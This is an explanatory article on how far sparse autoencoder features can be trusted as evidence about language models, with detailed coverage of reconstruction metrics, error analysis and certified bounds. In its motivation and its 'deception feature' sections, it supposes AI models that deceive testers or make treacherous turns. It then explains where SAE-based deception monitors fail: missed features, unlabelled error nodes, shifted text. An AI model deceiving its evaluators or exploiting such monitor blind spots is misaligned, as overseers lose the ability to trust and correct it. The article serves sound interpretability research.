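# How reliable are sparse autoencoder interpretations as evidence in AI safety research?

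## What does a sparse autoencoder say about a model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It produces an approximate copy of that activity using only a few units at a time from a very large set. Researchers call these units features. They give each feature a short description, such as "Arabic script" or "bugs in code", and use the features to explain what the larger model is doing as it processes text. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs.

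Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) appeal to AI safety researchers because behavioural testing can miss problems. A model may give acceptable answers in a test for reasons that do not hold outside it, and a model capable of deception could pass by deceiving its testers. An SAE feature for deception that activates during the test would be evidence from inside the model. The strength of that evidence depends on what an SAE measures and on assumptions, some still unsettled, about how language models store information.

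### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The list might hold 512 numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

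In the parts of the network where each number passes separately through a nonlinear function, researchers call the numbers neurons. The obvious way to interpret a network is to find out what kind of text makes each neuron fire. This sometimes gives a clear answer, but often the neuron is polysemantic, meaning it fires on several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher learns very little from knowing that such a neuron fired.

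One likely reason is that the model stores concepts along directions that don't line up with any single neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) sets out the two ideas behind this explanation. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to one direction in activation space, and the activation's length along that direction gives the concept's strength. When several concepts are present at once, the activation is the sum of their vectors. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model also stores more concepts than the space has dimensions, using directions that overlap. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

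When one stored concept is active, the directions that overlap with it also register some activity, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference does little harm as long as most concepts are absent from most texts, because concepts with overlapping directions are then rarely active together. The team showed this in tiny networks that had to store five synthetic features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important features one dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, in two opposed pairs. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

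If large language models do the same, neurons are the wrong unit to interpret, and researchers must recover the directions from the activations. It is not yet known whether the models do this. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat both ideas as unproven hypotheses. They list concepts that a single direction does not capture well and point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition.

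### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes both hypotheses as given and searches for the directions. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, with one number per feature. Its decoder turns the long list back into something close to the original activation. With x for the activation, feature i fires with strength

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is a list of learned weights, the dot stands for the dot product, and bᵢ is a learned offset. The operation that replaces negative numbers with zero has the name ReLU. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds everything up, together with a fixed offset c:

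x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

A feature in this sense is a direction plus a rule for when it fires. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and it usually has far more entries than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues, for example, focused mostly on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons.

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions, over millions or billions of activations, to make this loss small:

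‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The squared term measures the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the copy leaves out. The sum is a penalty on total firing strength (an L1 penalty), and it drives most features to exactly zero on any given token. It replaces a more direct penalty on the number of active features because, as Barez and colleagues explain, that number does not change when the strengths change slightly, so gradient descent has no gradient to use. Training keeps each direction at length one, because otherwise it could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match.

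Researchers have to choose the constant λ, which sets how heavily sparsity is weighted against accuracy. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) varied λ and found a smooth trade-off, with no sharp bend in the curve. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct decomposition.

The loss doesn't measure what a feature means or how the language model uses the activation afterwards. Bricken and colleagues note that the features could therefore, in theory, reflect patterns in the text alone and play no part in how the model works. A person or another language model assigns meaning later, by looking at texts on which a feature fires and writing a label for it.

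Most later designs change how the SAE limits the number of active features, partly because the L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. The penalty grows with activation strength, so features activate too weakly even when they are clearly present. The main variants work as follows.

- A ReLU SAE is the design above: it cuts negative values to zero and relies on the penalty to push down the small positive ones.
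- A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE applies that budget to a whole batch of tokens, so that one token may use more features than another.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets anything below it to zero and leaves values above it untouched.
- A Matryoshka SAE usually borrows the BatchTopK rule and adds nesting: a small group of features must rebuild the activation as well as it can alone, then a larger group that contains it, and so on up to the full dictionary.

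Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of features active on one token.

### A dictionary with three directions

Two dimensions are enough to show where such a dictionary succeeds and where it goes wrong. Take three directions of length one, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

This is a small example of superposition, and the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained learned triangles, among other arrangements. Here, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and sets negative results to zero.

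Suppose only the concept at 0 degrees is present, with strength 2, so the activation is (2, 0). The dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The encoder sets the negative ones to zero and the decoder returns 2d₁ = (2, 0), so the reconstruction is exact.

Now suppose that the concepts at 0 and 120 degrees are present together, each with strength 1. The activation is d₁ + d₂ = (½, √3/2), which has length 1 and points at 60 degrees. Its dot products with the three directions are ½, ½ and −1. The correct two features fire, but at half strength, so the decoder returns ½d₁ + ½d₂, which has the right direction but half the length. The missing half has a squared length of ¼, so 25% of the activation's squared length is unexplained. This error comes from the overlap between the directions. Since d₁ · d₂ = −½, each concept lowers the other's reading by ½. A dictionary's coherence is the largest absolute value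 of any such overlap, which here is ½.

In practice, encoder weights often differ from the decoder's directions, which lets training correct some interference. In this plane, though, encoder weights twice as long as the directions give the correct strengths for d₁ + d₂ but give d₁ a strength of 2 instead of 1 when it appears alone.

A dictionary can also be wrong when it reconstructs every activation perfectly. If we add a fourth direction at 60 degrees and keep only the largest dot product, as a TopK SAE with k = 1 would, both activations are now reconstructed exactly, but the sum of two concepts appears as one feature. This is an improvement as measured by the loss, since the error is zero and only one feature is active, yet the new feature represents neither concept. Elhage and colleagues have a similar intuition about real networks, where "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat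 plus car" looks like a mixture of two. The training loss doesn't include this distinction, so a combination that is common enough can get its own feature in the dictionary.

### From one-layer models to the hope of a complete list

Sparse autoencoders draw on sparse coding, which researchers used in the 1990s to break natural images into basic components. According to Barez and colleagues, those components resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Two groups popularized the idea for language models in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They found their features easier to describe than neurons or components from older statistical methods, although this advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a model with a single layer.

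One feature that the Anthropic team examined closely fires on Arabic script, which no single neuron in the model picks out. They tested it with two kinds of intervention common in this literature, ablation and steering, which both change the activation to see how the output changes. Ablation removes a direction, and removing this one made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Steering adds a direction or holds a feature at a high strength. When the team held features high, the model generated text that matched the features' labels.

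Both interventions work with a direction from any source. The main alternative to an SAE is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect a concept. To train a probe, somebody must first name the concept and collect examples of it. SAEs are attractive for safety work mainly because they can find features that nobody thought to look for.

In 2023 it was unclear whether these results would carry over to large models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) reported dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They included features for famous bridges and brain science, as well as for security flaws in code, sycophancy, deception and power-seeking. The same year, Leo Gao and colleagues applied TopK SAEs to OpenAI's GPT-4, and other groups have since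 published trained SAEs for open models.

Cunningham and colleagues hope only to have taken a step towards what they call the dream of enumerative safety, a term they trace to Elhage and colleagues. Researchers would list every feature in a model, explain the model's computations in terms of those features, and so guarantee that the model will not do something dangerous, such as deceive people.

Early results already counted against the literal version. Templeton and colleagues report that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be missing from the list of features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Several general features can together identify a borough that has no feature of its own, but someone reading the list would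 not find an entry for it.

The list of features also has no obvious length. When Bricken and colleagues increased the number of features from 512 to 4,096 and then 16,384, a single feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) became three features and then many more. They concede that the question of the correct number of features may not be well-posed on some accounts of superposition, in which case there would be no way to tell when the list was complete.

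### The claims behind "the deception feature fired"

A safety argument can get by with much less than a complete list. It may rest on one feature, in a sentence such as "the model's deception feature fired". That sentence is short for a chain of claims:

1. The reconstruction is adequate. What the SAE leaves out of the activation does not matter for the behaviour in question.
2. The direction is real. The model itself represents something along it.
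3. The label is right. The feature fires when deception is at issue, and not otherwise.
4. The model uses the feature. Its activity makes a difference to the output.
5. The feature signals the behaviour feared. The model is deceiving someone, and is not, for instance, reading about deception.

Each link can fail on its own. In the triangle, all three directions were correct, but the reconstruction lost a quarter of the second activation's squared length. Adding the fourth direction made the reconstruction complete, but that direction was wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap between reconstruction and correct directions on a larger scale. It tests SAEs on synthetic activations in 100 dimensions, generated from 3,200 known directions, so that an SAE's dictionary can be compared with the truth. In the simplest setting, a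 BatchTopK SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.67, where 1 is perfect. A researcher working on a real model would probably have found that respectable, but the dictionary had close matches for only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in the same setting, so the failure is not inevitable, but a real model comes with no list of true directions to check against.

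A feature's label can be wrong even when its direction is sound. If every text a labeller read concerned fraud, they might naturally label a feature "deception" when it fires on any transfer of money. A label can also imply that a feature covers more than it does. The Arabic script feature found by Bricken and colleagues doesn't fire on the common prefix "al-", where a different feature fires instead. A monitor that used only the Arabic script feature would miss those tokens, and its users couldn't tell this from the label.

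A real, well-labelled feature may still have no effect on the model's output. SAE training does not use that output, so a feature can track something that is present in the activation but has no further effect. A feature may also raise the probability of certain words only where other features have already ruled those words out. Researchers use ablation and steering to test for this.

The last step, from a working deception feature to the conclusion that a model is actually deceiving, matters most for safety, and the SAE provides the least evidence for it. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. They label one feature "treacherous turns", an AI safety term for a system behaving well until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Some of the texts that activate this feature most strongly are remarks about companies that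 change the terms after an acquisition. A model summarising a spy novel or refusing to help with a scam could plausibly activate a deception feature as strongly as a model that is lying.

The opposite report, that the deception feature did not activate, requires not only the claims about that feature but also that no other feature represents deception under a different label and that the reconstruction error contains no trace of it. So the argument again needs the complete list, at least for deception.

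## How much of the model's behaviour survives reconstruction?

Researchers check the first claim in the chain, that the reconstruction is adequate, by measuring how far the reconstruction is from the original activation and by putting it back into the model to see how the model's predictions change. Each check has a popular summary score that can make a poor reconstruction look good.

### Distance from the original activation

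The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² depends on how large a model's activations are, which differs between models and layers. Researchers therefore usually divide it by the variance of the activations:

fraction of variance unexplained = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation and E stands for an average over many tokens. Explained variance is one minus this fraction, so an SAE that always returned the average activation would score 0.

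This fraction gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, and in many language models one direction outweighs all the others. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to a few tokens whose activations contain some extremely large values. In the middle layers of the models they examined, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. Because an SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained fraction, where w is the direction's share of the variance. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

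This matters more for some released SAEs than for others, depending on how their developers prepared the activations. For Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs from Google, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the overall unexplained fraction. For the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the two fractions were nearly equal. For Qwen Scope, the ratio was almost 99, but it fell to about 1.03 when the researchers left out extreme activations, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training. Delisle and Tan also propose removing the dominant direction before encoding and adding it back afterwards. At the same sparsity, this reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44%.

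### Loss after splicing

To measure how much behaviour survives, researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. They compare the model's next-token loss with and without this replacement. This loss (cross-entropy) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. Some researchers prefer the KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with and without the replacement.

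A rise in loss of 0.3 means little to most readers, so many papers convert it into "loss recovered". The usual version takes as its worst case a model whose activation at that layer is all zeros:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_clean)

Suppose the clean loss is 2.0, the spliced loss is 2.3 and the loss with the layer set to zero is 12. The score is then (12 − 2.3)/(12 − 2), or 97%. Yet the model's perplexity, which is e raised to the loss and roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, has risen from 7.4 to 10. The score is high because setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so badly that almost any replacement does better. By the same formula, an unrelated and much weaker model with a loss of 3.0 would score 90%. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reports its results on this scale.

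*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss recovered of 98.2% for an SAE with 16 million features that reconstructed GPT-4's activations. On a more demanding measure, GPT-4 with the same SAE spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

This second measure relies on the regular way in which loss falls as training compute C grows, roughly L = E + A·C^(−α), where E is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Solving for C, the spliced model performs like one trained with this fraction of the original compute:

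((L_clean − E) / (L_spliced − E))^(1/α)

With illustrative values of α = 0.15 and a floor of E = 1.7, the rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.3 doubles the distance to the floor, and the fraction is about 1%. The splice therefore loses the benefit of about 99% of the training, even though it recovered 97% of the loss. The result is sensitive to the assumed curve, and with a floor of 1.5 the fraction is about 4%.

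Bushnaq (2024), in the LessWrong thread *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, guessed that most SAEs then available would score between 1% and 10%, and knew of none that scored higher than the GPT-4 SAE. He found most papers' scores hard to convert to this measure, and one reply pointed out that finding the right scaling curve for a model is also difficult. These figures are rough and two years old, but Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs*, still cited the 10% for GPT-4 as their example of how much splicing in an SAE degrades a model.

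More recent work tends to report the plain rise in loss, and some of the rises are small. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measured rises of 0.009 to 0.041 for SAEs on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, and 0.065 for a public SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, all on text unlike the SAEs' training text. Even 0.065 is a large rise for a well-trained model. On the illustrative curve above, with either floor, it would be equivalent to cutting the effective compute of a model with a clean loss of 2.0 by more than half.

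Another way to reduce the performance loss is to fine-tune the language model around a fixed SAE. Chen and colleagues closed 30–55% of the performance gap this way, according to a summary published by the research institute IAIFI. This is a problem for safety research because the features then describe the fine-tuned model, and they are evidence about the original only to the extent that the two models compute things in the same way.

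None of these scores shows that the features are right. The model's own neurons "reconstruct" an activation perfectly, and in synthetic tests, Korznikov and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders could reconstruct activations fairly well while recovering almost none of the true features. A bad score is more informative, because it means the features leave out something the model was using.

### What the error contains

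Leaving the reconstruction error out of an explanation would matter little if the error were random noise. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested whether it is, using GPT-2 Small. For each token, he replaced the activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions more, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer. Shrinking the original activation to the length of the SAE's output had almost no effect, so the shorter length doesn't explain the gap. The gap also remained when he replaced the activation of only a single token, so it isn't due to errors building up across a text.

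Gurnee himself suspected that the comparison might be unfair, because activations occupy some directions much more than others and a random error falls mostly along directions that have little effect on the model's output. A commenter on his post argued that the result could count in favour of SAEs. If the SAE has learned the directions that later layers read, a small error in a feature's strength changes what those layers read, whereas random noise is spread so thinly that the model filters it out.

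Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the comparison with more realistic errors. They took the difference between two other activations, scaled it to the size of the SAE's error, and added it to the original activation. Most of the gap disappeared, although the match varied a good deal between layers. SAE errors therefore do about as much damage as moving the activation the same distance along directions that real text produces. That damage isn't unusual for their size, but it means one can't dismiss the errors as noise.

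In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of an SAE's reconstruction error follows a pattern by fitting a linear map from the activation to the error on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and typically about half, so the error is not purely random. The size of the error was even easier to predict. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

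As dictionaries grow, the predictable part of the error shrinks, which suggests that it consists partly of features the SAE has not yet learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active features per token did. When the team trained new SAEs on each part separately, the one for the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less well and produced slightly less interpretable features. A better method of choosing feature strengths lowered the total error by 3–5% but barely reduced the unpredictable part. Both parts raised the spliced model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so a given amount of unpredictable error raised the loss about as much as the same amount of predictable error.

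Gao and colleagues had already found that their error curves fitted better with a floor that no dictionary size would remove. They speculated that some of what SAEs miss might be unstructured noise, while other researchers suspect curved representations (see the next section). The errors also recur in the same contexts, which is more troubling for a safety argument. A second, larger SAE from the same family is a weak check on the first, because both are likely to miss things in the same places.

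### Replacing several layers

Explaining a behaviour usually requires following a computation through several layers, and reconstruction errors accumulate when SAEs are applied at more than one of them. The layers after the first SAE compute with its imperfect reconstruction, so the second SAE receives an activation that differs from those it was trained to reconstruct, and then adds its own error.

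Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic faced this problem in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), when they tried to represent a model's computation as a graph of features. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A transcoder predicts a model component's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation. The cross-layer version reads the input to the block of neurons at one layer (the MLP) and uses sparse features to help predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. Replacing every MLP's output with these predictions gives a full replacement model. The largest replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of prompts, according to a Knowledge Atlas summary of the paper.

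For individual prompts, the team therefore uses a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that this model adds back the transcoder's error, computed for that prompt at each layer and token, which restores the original outputs exactly. The resulting attribution graph shows these corrections as error nodes beside the features. Error nodes affect later features and the answer, but they have no labels and their causes can't be traced.

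A local replacement model gives the same answer as the original model by construction, because error nodes supply whatever the features fail to reconstruct. This agreement is therefore not evidence that the features explain the answer. That depends on how much of the influence on the answer passes through features rather than error nodes. If an attribution graph shows no deception feature but error nodes carry much of the influence, the graph doesn't rule out deception.

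Even if the replacement closely matched the original model's behaviour, it might compute that behaviour differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines a small Boolean model whose computation is known in advance. The transcoder could rewrite a calculation with several successive steps as a sum of single-step ones and still produce the same behaviour. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this because the shallow version needs fewer active features. Preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

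### A certificate for the spliced model

All the measurements so far come from samples of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a guarantee that extends to new text from the same source. They freeze a language model and an SAE for one of its layers, keep the 64 strongest features on each token, and splice in the reconstruction. They call the spliced model a proxy. From 2.24 million tokens of calibration text they collect a pool of every feature that was among the strongest 64 at least once, and they define a second proxy that may use only features from this pool. On separate texts, each 32 tokens long, they measure three quantities:

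- the proxy risk R, which is the average loss of the pool-restricted proxy;
- the reconstruction-loss gap ε, the average absolute difference between the original model's loss on a text and the unrestricted proxy's;
- the uncovered share η, the proportion of texts on which the SAE uses a feature from outside the pool.

They count loss in bits per token and mix every prediction half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Without the mixing, a single confident mistake could have an unlimited loss. With it, all losses lie in a range of width Δ, which is about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The central inequality is

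loss of the original model ≤ R + ε + Δη

The proof has two steps. On any text, the original model's loss is at most the unrestricted proxy's loss plus the difference between the two losses, and averaging over texts gives the term ε. The two proxies are identical on any text for which the pool contains all the needed features. On the remaining share η of texts, their losses differ by at most Δ, which gives the last term.

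These are averages over all possible text, and a researcher has only N samples. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of N independent, bounded measurements is likely to stray from the true value. The pair apply it once to each of the three quantities and give each a third of the permitted failure probability δ, which they set at 5%. This adds a margin of

2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N)

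For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 texts, the sum is 6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748, or about 7.92 bits. The pair count a bound as informative if it is lower than the loss from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For Llama that loss is 16.97 bits, so this layer passes easily. GPT-2 Small at layer 6 (8.28 bits against 15.62) and Gemma-2B at layer 12 (7.72 against 17.97) also pass.

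The pair also compute a stricter bound that holds for every pool of the same size at once, adding a penalty that shrinks as N grows. All three models also pass it, with between 2,000 and about 5,000 texts.

In Llama-3-8B, the result depends heavily on the layer. The limit in the table is the value the bound would approach with unlimited text, and the last column gives the first sample size at which the stricter bound passed. Without the splice, the model has a loss of 5.29 bits and an accuracy of 63% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense.

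| Layer | Spliced loss (bits) | Same top token as original | HellaSwag accuracy | Limit of the bound (bits) | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 1% | 27% | 26.29 | never passes |
| 8 | 15.15 | 0% | 25% | 25.24 | never passes |
| 12 | 12.13 | 15% | 31% | 19.32 | never passes |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18% | 40% | 17.05 | never passes |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36% | 44% | 12.52 | 450,000 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 47% | 54% | 10.72 | 150,000 |
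| 28 | 7.84 | 50% | 56% | 10.55 | 90,000 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67% | 58% | 7.17 | 10,000 |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal investigated why early layers do so badly by comparing the original and spliced computations a few layers after the splice and again at the end. Early reconstructions were worse from the start, and subsequent layers severely amplified their errors. Late reconstructions started closer to the original, and the difference hardly grew. In GPT-2 Small, however, the bounds were similar at every depth.

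The collapse at Llama's early layers probably overstates the weakness of its SAEs. Their developers trained them to use 192 features per token, but the experiment allowed only a third as many, 64, so that all three models would have the same limit. Raising the limit to 128 at layer 30 reduced the number of texts needed for the stricter bound from about 5,000 to about 1,000.

### What the certificate licenses

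The bound is redundant as a guarantee about the language model, because Hoeffding's inequality can be applied directly to the model's own test loss. For Llama with about 5,000 texts, this gives a bound of 5.59 bits, compared with 8.24 through the SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this. They want to find out whether the route through the SAE preserves enough to yield any guarantee at all.

The standard for "enough" is very low. The bound is roughly the clean loss plus twice the gap, because the proxy's loss already includes the damage from reconstruction and the bound adds the gap again. Llama-3-8B has a clean loss of 5.29 bits, so the bound stays below the uniform guesser's 16.97 if the gap is under about 5.8 bits per token. At layer 20 the SAE passes this test even though the most likely next token differs between the spliced model and the original 64% of the time. Few people would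 accept an explanation of a model's behaviour that came from a system so unlike it. The measured gap, with its own margin of error, is more informative than the certificate.

In a side experiment, the pair removed from the layer 30 pool every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text, about 13% of the dictionary. At least one of these features had appeared in about 89% of the test texts, yet removing them raised the proxy's average loss only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. An SAE could therefore lack every rare feature and still score almost the same on any measure based on average loss, and features for sabotage or deception may well be rare in ordinary web text.

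Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also place the meaning of features outside the certificate's scope. To test whether the particular dictionary matters, they kept the strengths of the active features but assigned them to other features at random, and the reconstruction-loss gap grew substantially for all three models. But they note that a learned dictionary that nobody could interpret might react in the same way.

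### Text unlike the training text

The guarantee covers only new texts from the same source as the samples, in this case English web text. In another test, the researchers kept the same pool but replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones. The bounds became looser but remained informative. They failed when all the tokens were random. Safety researchers care most about cases in between, such as adversarial prompts, where the text makes sense but differs from the SAE's training data.

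Lim and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for this failure. On any body of text, activations concentrate along a limited number of directions, which span what they call the active subspace. They compare this with the subspace that the dictionary's directions mainly cover, and define the faithfulness gap as the distance between the two. If the text changes, the active subspace rotates while the dictionary stays fixed. They prove that the avoidable loss from projecting activations onto the dictionary's subspace is bounded above and below by constant multiples of the squared gap, so any misalignment causes some avoidable loss.

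The proposed repair, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, changes the decoder but not the encoder. It first rotates the dictionary onto the active subspace of the new text, moving the directions as little as possible. Then it refits the directions by regression so that the existing feature strengths reconstruct the new activations better, with penalties that keep the dictionary near its rotated position. The procedure needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new text and took under three seconds on the two smaller models.

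The team tested the method on web text dated after each model's training period, on financial filings, and on HaluEval, a set of prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. For SAEs on GPT-2 Small, the method lowered the change in loss on all three, including from 0.041 to 0.002 on HaluEval. The improvement on HaluEval was smaller for Pythia-1.4B, from 0.025 to 0.016, and smaller still for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.065 to 0.060. The method repairs SAEs on GPT-2 in half a second, but it may therefore do little for SAEs on the models that developers now deploy.

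The experiments also fit the geometric account less neatly than the theorems suggest. In a test with a transcoder on GPT-2, the rotation alone closed the faithfulness gap completely, but removing the 32 most important features then changed the output less than before (0.44 against 0.74 on the team's normalised scale), which counts as a loss of faithfulness. The regression alone left most of the gap open but raised the score to 0.85, and the two steps together raised it to 0.96. Aligning the subspaces seems to help the regression, but the gap alone doesn't predict how faithful the features will be.

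Anyone using the method for monitoring would also need to know that the text had changed and have a sample of it, which an attacker with a new kind of prompt would not supply in advance. The adapted features need checking again because, although each one fires on the same tokens with the same strength as before, its direction has changed, and so has its effect on the output. One of the team's examples uses a prompt that GPT-2 should complete with "American". Three features together favoured other words over nationalities before the adaptation, but favoured nationalities afterwards. Lim and colleagues warn that keeping the firing pattern does not guarantee that a feature keeps its meaning or its causal role.

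## What must representations look like for the method to work?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent an activation only as a sum of fixed directions, each with a strength of zero or more. It does this whatever the activations look like, so a list of active features is not evidence that the model stores its concepts in that form. If the model stores some concepts differently, the SAE can only approximate them with its fixed directions.

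### The regions an encoder can mark off

Because feature strengths can't be negative, two features can produce only activations in the wedge between their directions. More features can extend the wedge into more dimensions, and the general shape is called a cone. Covering a whole plane takes at least three directions, such as those at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in the earlier triangle.

The encoder also restricts which inputs a feature can fire on. A ReLU feature fires when wᵢ · x + bᵢ is above zero, which means x lies on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU threshold moves the boundary but leaves it flat. Suppose a model stored temperature along a straight line from cold to hot. One feature could fire on everything above 25 degrees, and another on everything below 5, but no single feature could fire only on mild weather, because a flat boundary crosses a straight line only once. If the line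 bent into an arc, a flat boundary could separate the middle from both ends, so one feature could fire only on mild weather.

A TopK encoder keeps only the k features with the highest scores. Ignoring offsets, doubling an activation doubles every feature's score, so the same k features are selected. The encoder can therefore separate concepts that lie in different directions, but not concepts that lie at different distances along the same direction. It also gives every token k features, regardless of how many directions the concepts present need.

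*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) concludes that each SAE design builds in assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts, and that these assumptions determine which concepts the SAE can detect, so switching designs can reveal some concepts and hide others. The paper finds that standard SAEs miss concepts when they ignore that some concepts need more dimensions than others and that flat boundaries can't always separate concepts.

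These assumptions also shape the features an SAE learns. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) mapped which feature fired most strongly at each point in the region of activation space that Llama-3.1-8B uses for days of the week. TopK SAEs divided the region by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty divided it along flat boundaries. A researcher who had only one of these SAEs could easily mistake its boundaries for the model's own.

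### How much overlap is too much?

Even if every concept were a direction, an SAE would still have to tell overlapping directions apart. This is always possible within a limit given by the dictionary's coherence, which is the largest overlap between any two of its directions.

Suppose an activation is a sum of k of the dictionary's directions, the strongest of which has strength a, and write μ for the coherence. The dot product of that strongest direction with the activation is at least a − (k − 1)μa, because each of the other k − 1 directions can take away at most μa. A direction that isn't part of the sum scores at most kμa. The right direction is certain to beat every wrong one if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to

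μ < 1/(2k − 1)

Bhalla and colleagues apply this classical result to concepts that occupy k dimensions instead of one. Their theorem assumes that the dictionary contains k directions spanning those dimensions, that its coherence is below the limit, and that the SAE reconstructs the concept well. Those k features alone then reconstruct the concept almost as well as the full SAE does. The proof assumes an idealised encoder that repeatedly picks the best-matching direction and subtracts what the chosen directions explain. It doesn't cover a trained SAE encoder, which scores all the features in one step and, unlike the idealised one, can't use negative strengths.

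SAEs on Google's small model Gemma 2 2B commonly have 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions. No set of N directions in d dimensions can have a coherence below the Welch bound, √((N − d)/(d(N − 1))), which is about 0.020 here. A dictionary that reached this bound would meet the condition for concepts of up to 24 dimensions. Random directions have a coherence of about 0.14 by the usual estimate, 2√(ln N / d), which allows at most 4 dimensions. A trained dictionary can be worse still, because one pair of near-duplicate features with an overlap of 0.5 lowers the limit to 1 dimension for the whole dictionary.

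The triangle has a coherence of 0.5, which is above the limit, and it shows what can go wrong there. When the first two concepts are present, the activation is d₁ + d₂, which equals −d₃. The idealised encoder therefore uses d₃ alone, with strength −1. This reconstructs the activation perfectly but identifies it with the third concept, which is absent, and misses the two that are present.

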